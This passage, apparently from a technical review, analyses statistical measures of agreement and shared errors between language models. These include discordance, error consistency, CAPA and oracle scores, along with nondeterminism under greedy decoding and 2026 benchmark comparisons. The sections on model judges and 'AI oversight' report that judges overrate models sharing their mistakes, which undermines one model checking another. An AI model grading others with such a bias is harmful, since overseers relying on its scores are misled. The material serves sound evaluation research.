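With repeated runs, a tester can measure each model's self-disagreement directly and find out how much of the discordance between two models is more than chance. Write a and b for the two models' success rates on an item. If the runs are independent, exactly one model is right with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Averaging over the items gives

discordance = average of (a + b − 2ab)

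Two runs of A differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of B with probability 2b(1 − b). The mean of the two self-disagreements is therefore

average self-disagreement = average of (a + b − a² − b²)

When we subtract this from the discordance, a and b cancel and only the squares and the product remain:

discordance − average self-disagreement = average of (a − b)²

The right side is the mean squared difference, across items, between the two models' success rates. It is zero only if both models have the same success rate on every item. More runs don't remove this part of the divergence.

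Here are four invented pairs of models, all with 70% accuracy:

| Pair | Discordance | Self-disagreement of each model | Lasting part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same success rate on each item, Beta distribution | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| Success rates that differ somewhat | 29% | 21% | 8% |
| Each has a 70% chance on every item | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Each always solves the same 70%, with unrelated errors | 42% | 0% | 42% |

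The last two pairs have the same accuracy and discordance. In one pair the models are effectively identical, and in the other pair each model reliably solves items that its counterpart reliably fails. A single run of each model isn't enough to distinguish the two pairs.

The square root of the lasting part is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' chances of solving an item. For the pair with 8%, that is about 28 percentage points. When accuracies differ, the lasting part also includes the square of the accuracy gap. Models at 80% and 60% therefore have a lasting part of at least 4%, even if the stronger one is 20 points more likely to solve every item.

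A tester needs at least two runs of each model on the same items. To use the data fully, the tester compares every run of A with every run of B, and each run with the other runs of the same model. Wang warns against comparing a run with itself. A run always agrees with itself, so including these comparisons makes self-disagreement look too low and the lasting part too high. With few runs, the estimate can also fall slightly below zero by chance.

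### Whether deterministic decoding rules out noise

Yang and Wang were wrong to infer from deterministic decoding that the disagreement they found wasn't random noise. Greedy decoding should reduce self-disagreement to zero, so the formula then counts all the discordance as lasting. Suppose that on a two-option question, model A gives the right option a probability of 51% and model B gives it 49%. With random sampling, each model is right about half the time, and the lasting part on this question is 0.02², or 0.0004. With greedy decoding, A is always right and B is always wrong, so the lasting part is 1, even though neither model has changed.

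A test on CRUXEval, a benchmark of questions about what short programs do, suggests that such cases are common enough to matter. Wang compared models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is and is zero in greedy decoding. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. The lower temperature made each model more consistent without making the models more alike, so variation that had looked like chance now looked like a stable difference between them.

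This evidence comes from one benchmark, and Wang notes an exception when models write out their reasoning before answering. Models are usually prompted to do this on MMLU-Pro, so the result may not fully apply to Yang and Wang's data.

Running one model in different software gives a more direct counterexample. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models in six inference engines, the programs that carry out a model's calculations. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, used greedy decoding, and sent one request at a time. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 4B scored 35.9% in one engine and 38.9% in another, a difference of six questions. Neither score varied over twelve runs, so the difference is repeatable, but it can't reflect a difference in what two models have learned, because both scores come from the same model.

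### How often greedy answers change

Greedy decoding isn't always repeatable either. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. If results are rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, servers process many requests together and add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. A model's probabilities can therefore depend slightly on which other requests arrive at the same time. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

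*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) reports that Qwen3 4B solved a GSM8K problem correctly, with the answer 26, in all three runs with the standard settings. When Rane turned on a feature that saves time by reusing earlier calculations, the new response matched the old one word for word through the first 46% of its text, then included one extra word and ended with the wrong answer, 13.

Rane ran 3,380 items from five benchmarks in this way. Restarting the server alone changed 24.6% of the texts, 3.0% of the final answers and 1.4% of the marks. Sending the same requests in a different order changed 1.7% of the marks. Long answers were the most likely to change, since each token is another chance to diverge. Reordering changed about 6% of the marks on MATH500 but no more than 0.4% on MMLU.

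The effects were even smaller in Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, where models picked an option without writing out any reasoning. Restarting the model or changing the engine, batch size or calculation routine changed 0 to 0.9% of 2,400 decisions, while 4-bit compression changed 3.5 to 5.8%.

Customers of a commercial model can't control the server. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two OpenAI models to repeatedly judge answers to 29 questions. At temperature 1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini changed 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts. At temperature 0, they still changed 2.8% and 7.9%.

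Changing the number format can affect answers more than a restart does. The same model may run in either of two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between them changed the text of 49–100% of answers, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5 3B, the switch changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of GSM8K prompts. On HumanEval's programming tasks, only 26% of that model's texts stayed identical, but 98% of the programs got the same result. Small margins were again the cause. In a test with a smaller model, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in about half of the cases where the texts diverged.

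| What changed, with greedy decoding | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Server restart | Rane | 1.4% of marks |
| Order of requests | Rane | 1.7% of marks |
| Restart, engine, batch size or calculation routine | Blagojevich and Sunderland | 0–0.9% of decisions |
| Nothing but time, on a company's servers | *The Coin Flip Judge?* | 2.8% and 7.9% of verdicts |
| BF16 or FP16 | Du and colleagues | 19% of marks for one model on GSM8K |
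| Inference engine | Pape and colleagues | 27% of answers in one case |

The 27% is for a small reasoning model on GSM8K, and the model also scored 16.6 points lower in that engine. Pape and colleagues trace part of the variation between engines to default settings that a tester could correct, so rounding alone probably doesn't explain a figure this high.

Answers seem to change too little between ordinary reruns to explain most of the disagreement Yang and Wang found. Even the most similar pair of models in their study gave different answers to 16% of the questions, while restarting the server changed about 3% of final answers in Rane's test. That test used one small model, and the commercial models in the judging test were less stable. But noise of this size would account for only a small part of the 38% disagreement between two strong models on MMLU-Pro, the highest for any such pair.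 So Yang and Wang are probably right that most of the disagreement would recur if someone repeated their comparison exactly. Single greedy runs can't show how much of it comes from near-ties that happened to fall one way.

Rane's experiment shows how easily the two get confused. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed 3.4% of the marks. Reordering the requests would have changed about half as many, which left 1.7 points as the apparent effect of compression. Rane then repeated everything with calculation routines that always add numbers in the same order. Reruns now agreed completely, and 8-bit weights still changed 3.4% of the marks. With no noise to subtract, the apparent effect of compression doubled to 3.4 points, although the total was almost the same as before. The same pattern appeared on CRUXEval, where the noise came from random sampling instead of rounding.

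Estimating the noise takes several runs. Rane restarted the server three times, and pairs of these runs differed on anywhere from 25 to 62 items. Rane's own test wrongly flagged the third run as a changed model when the baseline included only the two runs that differed least.

### Changes in wording

Yang and Wang also kept the prompt fixed, whereas *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) measured the effect of slightly rewording French test questions. It divided the originally correct answers of six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models into four equal groups by margin. The group with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 97% of the answers that turned wrong, compared with the 25% expected if margins made no difference. Rewording therefore mostly changes answers to near-tied questions, as compression and rounding do.

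A tester can include the effect of wording in the formula by using a different wording for each run. The success rates a and b are then averages over both wordings and random choices, and answers that depend on the phrasing count towards self-disagreement. If every run uses the same prompt, those answers count towards the lasting part instead. Someone who wants to know whether two models differ in knowledge should vary the wording. A fixed prompt is more relevant for a researcher who will label a whole dataset with it, because its wording will affect the labels.

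## Measuring overlap beyond chance

Two accurate models will be both right or both wrong on most items, even if their errors are unrelated. With unrelated errors, two models at 90% accuracy agree in this way on 82% of items, compared with 50% of items for two models at 50% accuracy. To measure how similar two models are, we first have to account for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce.

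### Error consistency

The standard way to do this comes from research on vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks work the way people do. Two systems can reach the same accuracy with very different strategies, but if they share a strategy, they should fail on the same images. Their measure is

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

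Observed agreement is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share we would expect if their errors were independent, pA × pB + (1 − pA) × (1 − pB), where pA and pB are the systems' accuracies. Agreement beyond chance is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). It is 1 if the systems are right and wrong on exactly the same items, 0 if they agree only as often as their accuracies predict, and negative if they tend to fail on different items. Statisticians call this formula Cohen's kappa and use it to compare two people's ratings.

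One minus the agreement is the discordance, so the formula shortens to

error consistency = 1 − (discordance / discordance with independent errors)

For example, Cohere's Command R+ and its 8-bit copy disagreed on 12.4% of the GSM8K problems, with one right and the other wrong. If their errors were independent, their accuracy of 69.5% would lead to disagreement on 42.4% of the problems, so their error consistency is 0.71 (1 − 12.4/42.4).

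Geirhos and colleagues had people and networks sort the same altered images into 16 categories, such as dog or chair. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with each other than the people were with each other. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three.

Error consistency can reach 1 only if both models have the same accuracy. Suppose one model scores 90%, another scores 60%, and the stronger one solves every question the weaker one does. Their discordance is 30%, independent errors would give 42%, and the error consistency is only 0.29. A low value for a pair with unequal accuracy is therefore not evidence that the weaker model solves questions the stronger one can't.

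When two models have nearly solved a small benchmark, a single question can change their error consistency a lot. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model with 94% accuracy fails 12. Two such models have an error consistency of −0.06 if they share no failures, 0.02 if they share one and 0.11 if they share two. If their errors were independent, they would still share two or more failures about one time in six. Geirhos and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments with independent pairs to find the range of values that chance alone produces, and a similar simulation is worth running for any small benchmark.

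Error consistency may be well below 1 even between two runs of the same model. Under the Beta distribution described earlier, two random runs of one model get different marks half as often as two models with unrelated errors, so their error consistency is 0.5. Two different models could hardly score higher, so 0.5 may be close to the practical maximum when comparing single runs.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 vision models with ten people who had identified objects from their silhouettes. People don't always agree with each other, so the study used their average consistency with each other as the ceiling. Of the models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those reached the ceiling. For language models, the equivalent ceiling would be the error consistency between repeated runs of the same model.

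### The same wrong answer

Like discordance, error consistency ignores which wrong answers the models give.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option among the questions that both got wrong. It used answers from a Hugging Face leaderboard and from HELM. The table compares the results with the rate for models that pick among the wrong options at random.

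| Benchmark | Models | Same wrong answer when both fail | Expected from random picks | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (Hugging Face) | 349 | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| MMLU (HELM) | 71 | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

The two results are more similar than they look, because they come to 0.34 and 0.40 when rescaled so that 0 is the random rate and 1 is perfect agreement. Some pairs of models agree far more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models.

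Random picking is an easy baseline to beat. Suppose every MMLU-Pro question had two or three equally tempting wrong options, and models never chose the other wrong ones. Two models with nothing else in common would then pick the same wrong option between a third and half of the time when both are wrong, and the observed 42% falls within that range. The result shows that models tend to choose the same wrong options, but the cause could be the way people wrote the questions.

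This measure also doesn't reflect how often two models fail on the same item. Two models with 70% accuracy on 1,000 items might share either 90 or 300 failures, and the measure could be 42% in both cases.

### Combining both in one number

CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, takes in both shared failures and shared wrong answers. It comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and uses the same formula as error consistency, but agreement now means giving the same answer. Expected agreement changes to match. If every item has k options, it is

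expected agreement = pA × pB + (1 − pA) × (1 − pB) / (k − 1)

The second term is the chance that both models pick the same one of the k − 1 wrong options. If k varies between items, we average 1 / (k − 1) over them. Free-text questions have so many possible wrong answers that the second term is close to zero.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For each item, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This sum is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Observed agreement is the average of these sums over all items. Expected agreement uses each model's average probability for the right option in place of its accuracy.

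Using probabilities helps with near-ties, such as the earlier case in which two almost identical models split 51% to 49% in opposite directions. The full version counts such an item as about 50% agreement instead of none.

The drawback is that a low CAPA can then come from the models' uncertainty, even if the models don't differ. Suppose two identical models each give the right option 70% probability on every item and spread the remaining 30% evenly over the wrong ones. Their observed agreement equals the expected agreement, so their CAPA is 0, the same as for two unrelated models. Identical models that put all their probability on one option would score 1.

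| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Matching marks, beyond what the accuracies predict | Which wrong answers the models give | Both models' marks on every item |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Matching wrong answers among shared failures | How often the models fail together | Both models' answers and the key |
| CAPA | Matching answers, beyond what the accuracies predict | Whether the excess comes from shared failures or from matching wrong answers | Both models' answers, the key and the number of options, plus probabilities for the full version |

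Without probabilities, a tester can still calculate CAPA by giving each model's chosen option a probability of 1 and the rest 0.

### One pair on every measure

Take two invented models with 70% accuracy and a discordance of 21%, which is typical of the pairs that Wang compared. Each model alone is right on 10.5% of the items, both are right on 59.5%, and both are wrong on 19.5%. Suppose they choose the same wrong answer on 42% of those shared failures, the MMLU-Pro average that Kim and colleagues found. The table sets this pair between two extremes, for 1,000 questions with ten options each:

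| | Identical answers | Example pair | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one model right | 0 | 210 | 420 |
| Both wrong | 300 | 195 | 90 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 300 | 82 | 10 |
| Different answers | 0 | 323 | 500 |
| Error consistency | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 42% | 11% |
| CAPA (without probabilities) | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |

The example combines averages from different sets of models, so it is an illustration rather than a measurement. It still shows how two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. Yang and Wang stress how often models with similar scores disagree, while Kim and colleagues stress how often models make the same mistakes. The two models in the example give different answers to 32% of the questions, within the 16–38% range that Yang and Wang found for strong models on MMLU-Pro. They also give the same wrong answer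 to 82 questions, about eight times as many as independent models would.

The two claims use different baselines. A disagreement of 32% is high compared with identical models, which a reader might expect from equal scores, but low compared with independent models, which would disagree on 50% of questions. The right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to replace one model with another should compare the pair with identical models, while someone who hopes a second model will catch the first one's errors should compare the pair with independent models.

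### More accurate models share more errors

Kim and colleagues also estimated that the rate of shared wrong answers on the Hugging Face data was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 5 points higher on the Hugging Face data and 13 or 14 points higher on HELM. The effect of accuracy held even for models from different companies, so choosing two good models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors.

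*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same trend in CAPA. The paper divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on MMLU-Pro, including in each of its 14 subjects. Both studies draw on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so neither fully confirms the other. The leaderboard's models date from early 2025 or before.

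Part of the rise in CAPA could come from confidence. If better models put more of their probability on one option, the same similarity between them would produce a higher CAPA. The paper's comparison of models with about 7 billion parameters is consistent with this. CAPA was 0.01 to 0.06 between untuned models and 0.06 to 0.17 between versions trained further to follow instructions. The paper suggests this is because developers use similar instruction data, but it also notes that the instruction-tuned models are overconfident. Confidence can't explain the whole trend, because similarity also rose with accuracy when measured from the chosen answers alone and when measured with error consistency.

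Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the overlap. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 items and two models answer all 30 correctly. Those items make up a tenth of the models' shared failures if they share 300, but half if they share only 60. As models improve, errors in the key could therefore account for a larger share of their apparent shared errors.

### How uneven difficulty produces shared errors

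Error consistency and CAPA compare two models' overlap with that of a pair that fails at random across the whole benchmark. But uneven difficulty alone makes models' results more alike, as in the earlier example of a benchmark with an easy half and a hard half.

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested models on 1,125 questions from real research. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to make a molecule, but only 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a measurement chemists use to identify molecules. If a test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, and a second model had the same two scores with errors independent of GPT-5's within each kind, each model would score 54% overall. Their discordance would be about 30%, compared with the 50% predicted from their overall accuracies. Their error consistency would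 be 0.39, entirely because both models score lower on the NMR questions.

Song and colleagues found this pattern in four leading models of 2025: GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across topics was above 0.8. The models therefore tended to do worse on the same topics, but this doesn't show that they failed the same questions within a topic. Some evidence that they did comes from 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. All four models made the same mistake on four of these questions. If each model independently failed 30% of such questions, a set of 22 would have only about a one-in-six chance of including any question that all four failed. Song and colleagues suspect that similar training data caused the overlap, although the four questions could also have been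 unusually hard.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the Hugging Face and HELM data with difficulty included. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study with Kim.) They used item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. In their version, the probability of a right answer rises with

a × θ + d

where θ is the model's ability, d reflects how easy the item is, and a reflects how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. They estimated these numbers from the results, subtracted the predicted probability of success from each model's actual mark, and checked whether what was left still correlated between models.

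When they gave every item the same difficulty, the correlations were strongly positive, as in the earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that models share errors only because some questions are hard. Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from how many models failed it. If every model in the sample has the same gap in its training, the method counts the questions they all fail because of that gap as hard. When they fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models' errors seemed to almost disappear. It reappeared as they added other companies' models, because some of the questions that had looked hard were hard only for OpenAI's models.

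They also proved, more generally, that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, we can invent item properties that make the models look independent. How much overlap is "beyond chance" therefore depends on which item properties the chance baseline accounts for. On HELM, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were independent or just too alike for the method to work. On the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that those models share some errors for reasons other than difficulty.

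*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* dismissed difficulty as a major explanation for similarity because it was about the same on easy and hard questions, with only a slight increase on the hardest. That check is too weak because similarity can come from mixing easy and hard questions, as in the GPT-5 example, where there is none within either group.

The order of the options can also make models fail together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, searched the results of 24 models for questions they tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would explain. The strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options to other letters, the pattern followed the letters, not the questions. The pattern also depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. When that model was removed, only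 a smaller excess remained.

The cause of shared errors matters mainly to someone who wants to explain them or train a model that avoids them. A model used to check another misses the errors they share, whatever their cause.

### When one model grades another

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so developers often let one model judge another's. The simplest kind of judge answers each question itself and marks the other model right whenever the two answers match. The error in the resulting score is then

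judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of items with the same wrong answer − share that only the judged model gets right

The judge gives credit for mistakes it shares and withholds credit for right answers it doesn't know. In these invented cases, the judge's own accuracy is 80%:

| Judged model | True accuracy | Same wrong answer as the judge | Right where the judge is wrong | Judged accuracy |
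|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, from another company | 60% | 9% | 5% | 64% |
| Weaker, from the judge's company | 60% | 12% | 5% | 67% |
| Stronger | 90% | 4% | 14% | 80% |

The two weaker models are equally good, but the one from the same company as the judge scores three points higher because it shares more of the judge's mistakes. The stronger model loses ten points. A perfect model would score only 80%, which is the judge's own accuracy.

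Kim and colleagues tried this with real models, using the most accurate model from each company or family as a judge. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and some gave a large extra boost to models from their own company. Every judge also underrated models more accurate than itself.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested a more realistic kind of judge. Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions were correct. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%, so the judge reversed their order.

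Judges also favoured similar models from other families. The correlation between CAPA and the judge's score averaged 0.84, but part of this could arise because better models tend to be more similar to a good judge and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Banning judges from grading their own company's models is therefore not enough to prevent this bias. Developers should also check the judge against an answer key, separately for each model it grades, because the size of the error differs between models.

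A correlation can't show that similarity causes the higher scores. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which the paper describes as an open problem.

### What agreement tells us about correctness

An answer is more likely to be right if two models both give it, but shared errors weaken this evidence. The example pair above gives the same answer to 677 of 1,000 questions, and 595 of those answers are right. Agreement raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 88%. With independent errors, the chance would be 98%, so the pair's shared answers are wrong about six times as often as independence would imply.

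Agreement between repeated runs of one model can be even less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On 77% of GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate. When it reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

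In another comparison, which Ding describes as exploratory, GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models shared confident wrong answers more often than a chance baseline predicted. GPT-4.1 got only about half of these questions right, while the best models now get about 94%, so confident errors on this benchmark must be much rarer today. We can't infer from this whether today's models share a smaller fraction of their remaining errors.

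Adding more models helps less than one might hope. For N models whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If two models are equally accurate, ρ equals their error consistency. At the example pair's value of 0.5, a panel of 32 models is equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding more models can't raise that above two.

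*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports almost exactly this result with real models. The 32 judges answered three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Measured by right and wrong answers, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. Measured by how well it reproduced the division of human opinion on each question, it was worth somewhat more, 2.3 to 3.75 people.

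The choice of judges for a panel matters more than their number. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The new panels had more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A strong judge adds little to a panel if the other members make the same mistakes.

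Song and colleagues also expect a majority vote among models from different companies to help little on the hardest scientific questions. If most of the models make the same mistake, the majority answer will be wrong.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate shared errors because they offer every model the same few wrong answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, avoided this by asking 15 open models to estimate quantities. Any number is possible in such a task, and one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but the errors hardly cancelled. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After allowing for that tendency, different models' errors on the same question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

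Similar training text or misleading questions could explain this. Errors in the answer key probably explain only a little of it, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious keys changed the models' average errors by about 5%. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families.

Averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies had been as likely to guess too high as too low on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. None of the 4,928 mixtures of different models was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model in that mixture.

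Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the answers were only about 2% more accurate than those of a single copy working alone.

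## Which problems the leading models of 2026 solve in common

Most of the overlap measurements so far come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Several benchmarks published in 2026 show which tasks newer models solve in common. On one, the stronger models solve almost every task that the weaker models solve. On others, each of the two leading models solves many tasks that the other fails.

### Proofs: almost everything the weaker model solves

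*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) tests how well models formalize mathematics, which means writing proofs in a language that a computer can check. The benchmark has 341 tasks from 24 sources, mostly university lecture notes. For each task, the model gets a theorem stated in the proof language Lean, along with the ordinary proof from the source, and has to write a proof that Lean accepts. It can test partial proofs as it works and spend up to $200 per task.

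Nine models made one scored attempt at each task. GPT-6 Astra solved 281, Claude Opus 5 came second with 211, and the weakest model solved 150. Between them, the nine models solved 282 different tasks, Astra's 281 plus one on elliptic curves that Astra missed.

In 30 of the 36 possible pairs, the stronger model solved at least 95% of the tasks the weaker one solved. Eight of those pairs include Astra, which is far ahead of the rest, but 22 of the other 28 pairs also reach 95%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash are fairly close, with 201 and 179 solved tasks. They solved 173 of the same tasks, so Gemini solved only six that Sol failed. If their errors were independent, Gemini would have solved about 73 of the tasks Sol failed.

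Even those six may be partly due to luck. Arnal and colleagues ran both models three times on 72 of the tasks, and each model got the same result in all three runs on 69 of them. On the other three tasks, two of the three pairs of runs differ, so two runs of one model differ on about 2.8% of tasks. That is nine or ten tasks over the full benchmark, and the second run would solve about half of them after the first run failed. A second run of Sol could therefore solve about five tasks that its first run failed, nearly as many as the six that Gemini solved.

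### Programming and office work: the leaders' results cross

The results are different on the 100 programming tasks that *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected from practising engineers. Each task is a short request to change a real software project, scored by hidden checks that allow partial credit. Seven models attempted each task five times, though one model had no valid run on one task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

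The task scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, the two leading models, have a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra ahead on six.

Chance can't explain most of these large gaps. On a typical task, the standard deviation between runs is 13.6 points for Opus 5.5 and 7.3 for Astra. Averaging over five runs reduces these to about 6.1 and 3.3 points, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 7 points. A 40-point gap is nearly six times that. Some tasks vary more than this, so a few of the 14 gaps could still be due to chance.

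*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) reports an even smaller overlap, but on weaker evidence. Its 223 tasks describe professional situations in which the obvious approach is wrong. In one, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline, and a good response points out that the buyer's hurry suggests the company is worth more than the offer. A response passes only if another model judges that it meets every mandatory criterion.

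Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 of the 219 tasks for which it has a valid result, and GPT-5.4 passed 47 of 223. Both models passed 26 tasks, Opus alone passed another 35, and GPT-5.4 alone passed another 21. If their successes were unrelated, we would expect them to share about 61 × 47 / 223, or 13 tasks. The actual overlap is about twice that, but it would have been 47 if Opus had passed every task that GPT-5.4 passed.

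Maloo ran each model three times and kept only the run with the best total, so the overlap compares a single run of each. A model's best and worst totals typically differed by one to three points, but many individual task results can change between runs even when the total barely does. The two models' average pass rate is 24%. Under the Beta assumption used earlier for repeated runs, two runs of one model with that pass rate would differ on about 41 tasks (18%), compared with the 56 on which these two models differ.

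Maloo divides the number of tasks both models passed by the number that at least one passed, which gives an overlap of 26 / 82, or 32%. He finds this surprisingly far from the 77% expected if one model had passed every task the other did. But under the Beta assumption, two runs of the same model would overlap by only about 45%, so 77% is too high a standard. Maloo concedes that a single ability plus noise could also fit the results. The two discarded runs of each model would show how much noise there is.

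The scoring may add to the noise. Most tasks have five mandatory criteria, and failing one means failing the task. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of satisfied criteria at random, it would fail 23% of the responses that met all five.

### Puzzles: a smaller difference than it seems

The results on puzzles fall between those on the proofs and the office tasks. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 riddles, ciphers and other text puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. All nine completed 193 of the puzzles without a technical error. Of those 193, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 148 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 139. Both models solved 127, compared with about 107 expected if their errors were independent. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 21 that Opus missed, and Opus solved 12 that GPT-6.1 Sol missed.

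Sharma and colleagues ran both models a second time to test whether hints helped. About 210 of the puzzles had no hints, so their prompts were identical in both runs, and the results show how much each model varies from run to run. Accuracy on these puzzles changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and 9 to 13 from wrong to right. A second run of GPT-6.1 would therefore solve about as many of the puzzles its first run missed as Opus 5.5 did.

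We can correct for this noise by dividing the error consistency between the two models by the geometric mean of each model's error consistency with itself across repeated runs. Statisticians call this a correction for attenuation. Error consistency is close to an ordinary correlation when models have similar accuracy, so we can also roughly compare these results with those from the programming tasks, where partial credit makes a count of solved tasks less useful.

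| Benchmark and pair | Tasks | Runs compared | Solved by both | Only stronger / only weaker | Consistency | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoformBench: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 341 | One each | 173 | 28 / 6 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Puzzling-Bench: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | One each | 127 | 21 / 12 | 0.55 | 0.75–0.8 |
| KWBench: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 223 | Best of three each | 26 | 35 / 21 | 0.32 | 0.32–0.64 |
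| ExpertCrowd-SWE: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 100 | Five each | – | – | 0.42 (correlation) | About 0.44 |

The range for KWBench covers noise levels from zero to the amount the Beta assumption implies. The correction hardly changes the figure for ExpertCrowd-SWE because averaging five runs had already removed most of the noise. ExpertCrowd-SWE is therefore better evidence that two leading models have lasting differences, even though KWBench has the lowest raw figure.

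### The oracle score

Benchmark papers often summarise how well models complement each other with an oracle score, the score reached if we could always pick the best answer for each item. For two models with right-or-wrong marks, the oracle solves everything that at least one of them solves. This gives

oracle score = average accuracy of the two models + discordance / 2

On the 193 puzzles, GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 have an average accuracy of 74.4% and a discordance of 17.1%, so their oracle score is 82.9%.

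The trouble is that a model also complements itself. If a model with 70% accuracy runs twice under the Beta assumption, the runs differ on 21% of items and their oracle score is 80.5%. No second model was involved, and nobody could reach 80.5% by choosing between the runs in advance, since both have the same chance on every item. Someone would have to see the answers and recognise the right one. The score continues to rise with more runs:

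| Runs of one model with 70% accuracy | Oracle score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 80.5% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 93% |

An oracle score for several models, each run once, combines this effect with real differences between the models. A fair baseline is the oracle score of the best model alone over the same total number of runs.

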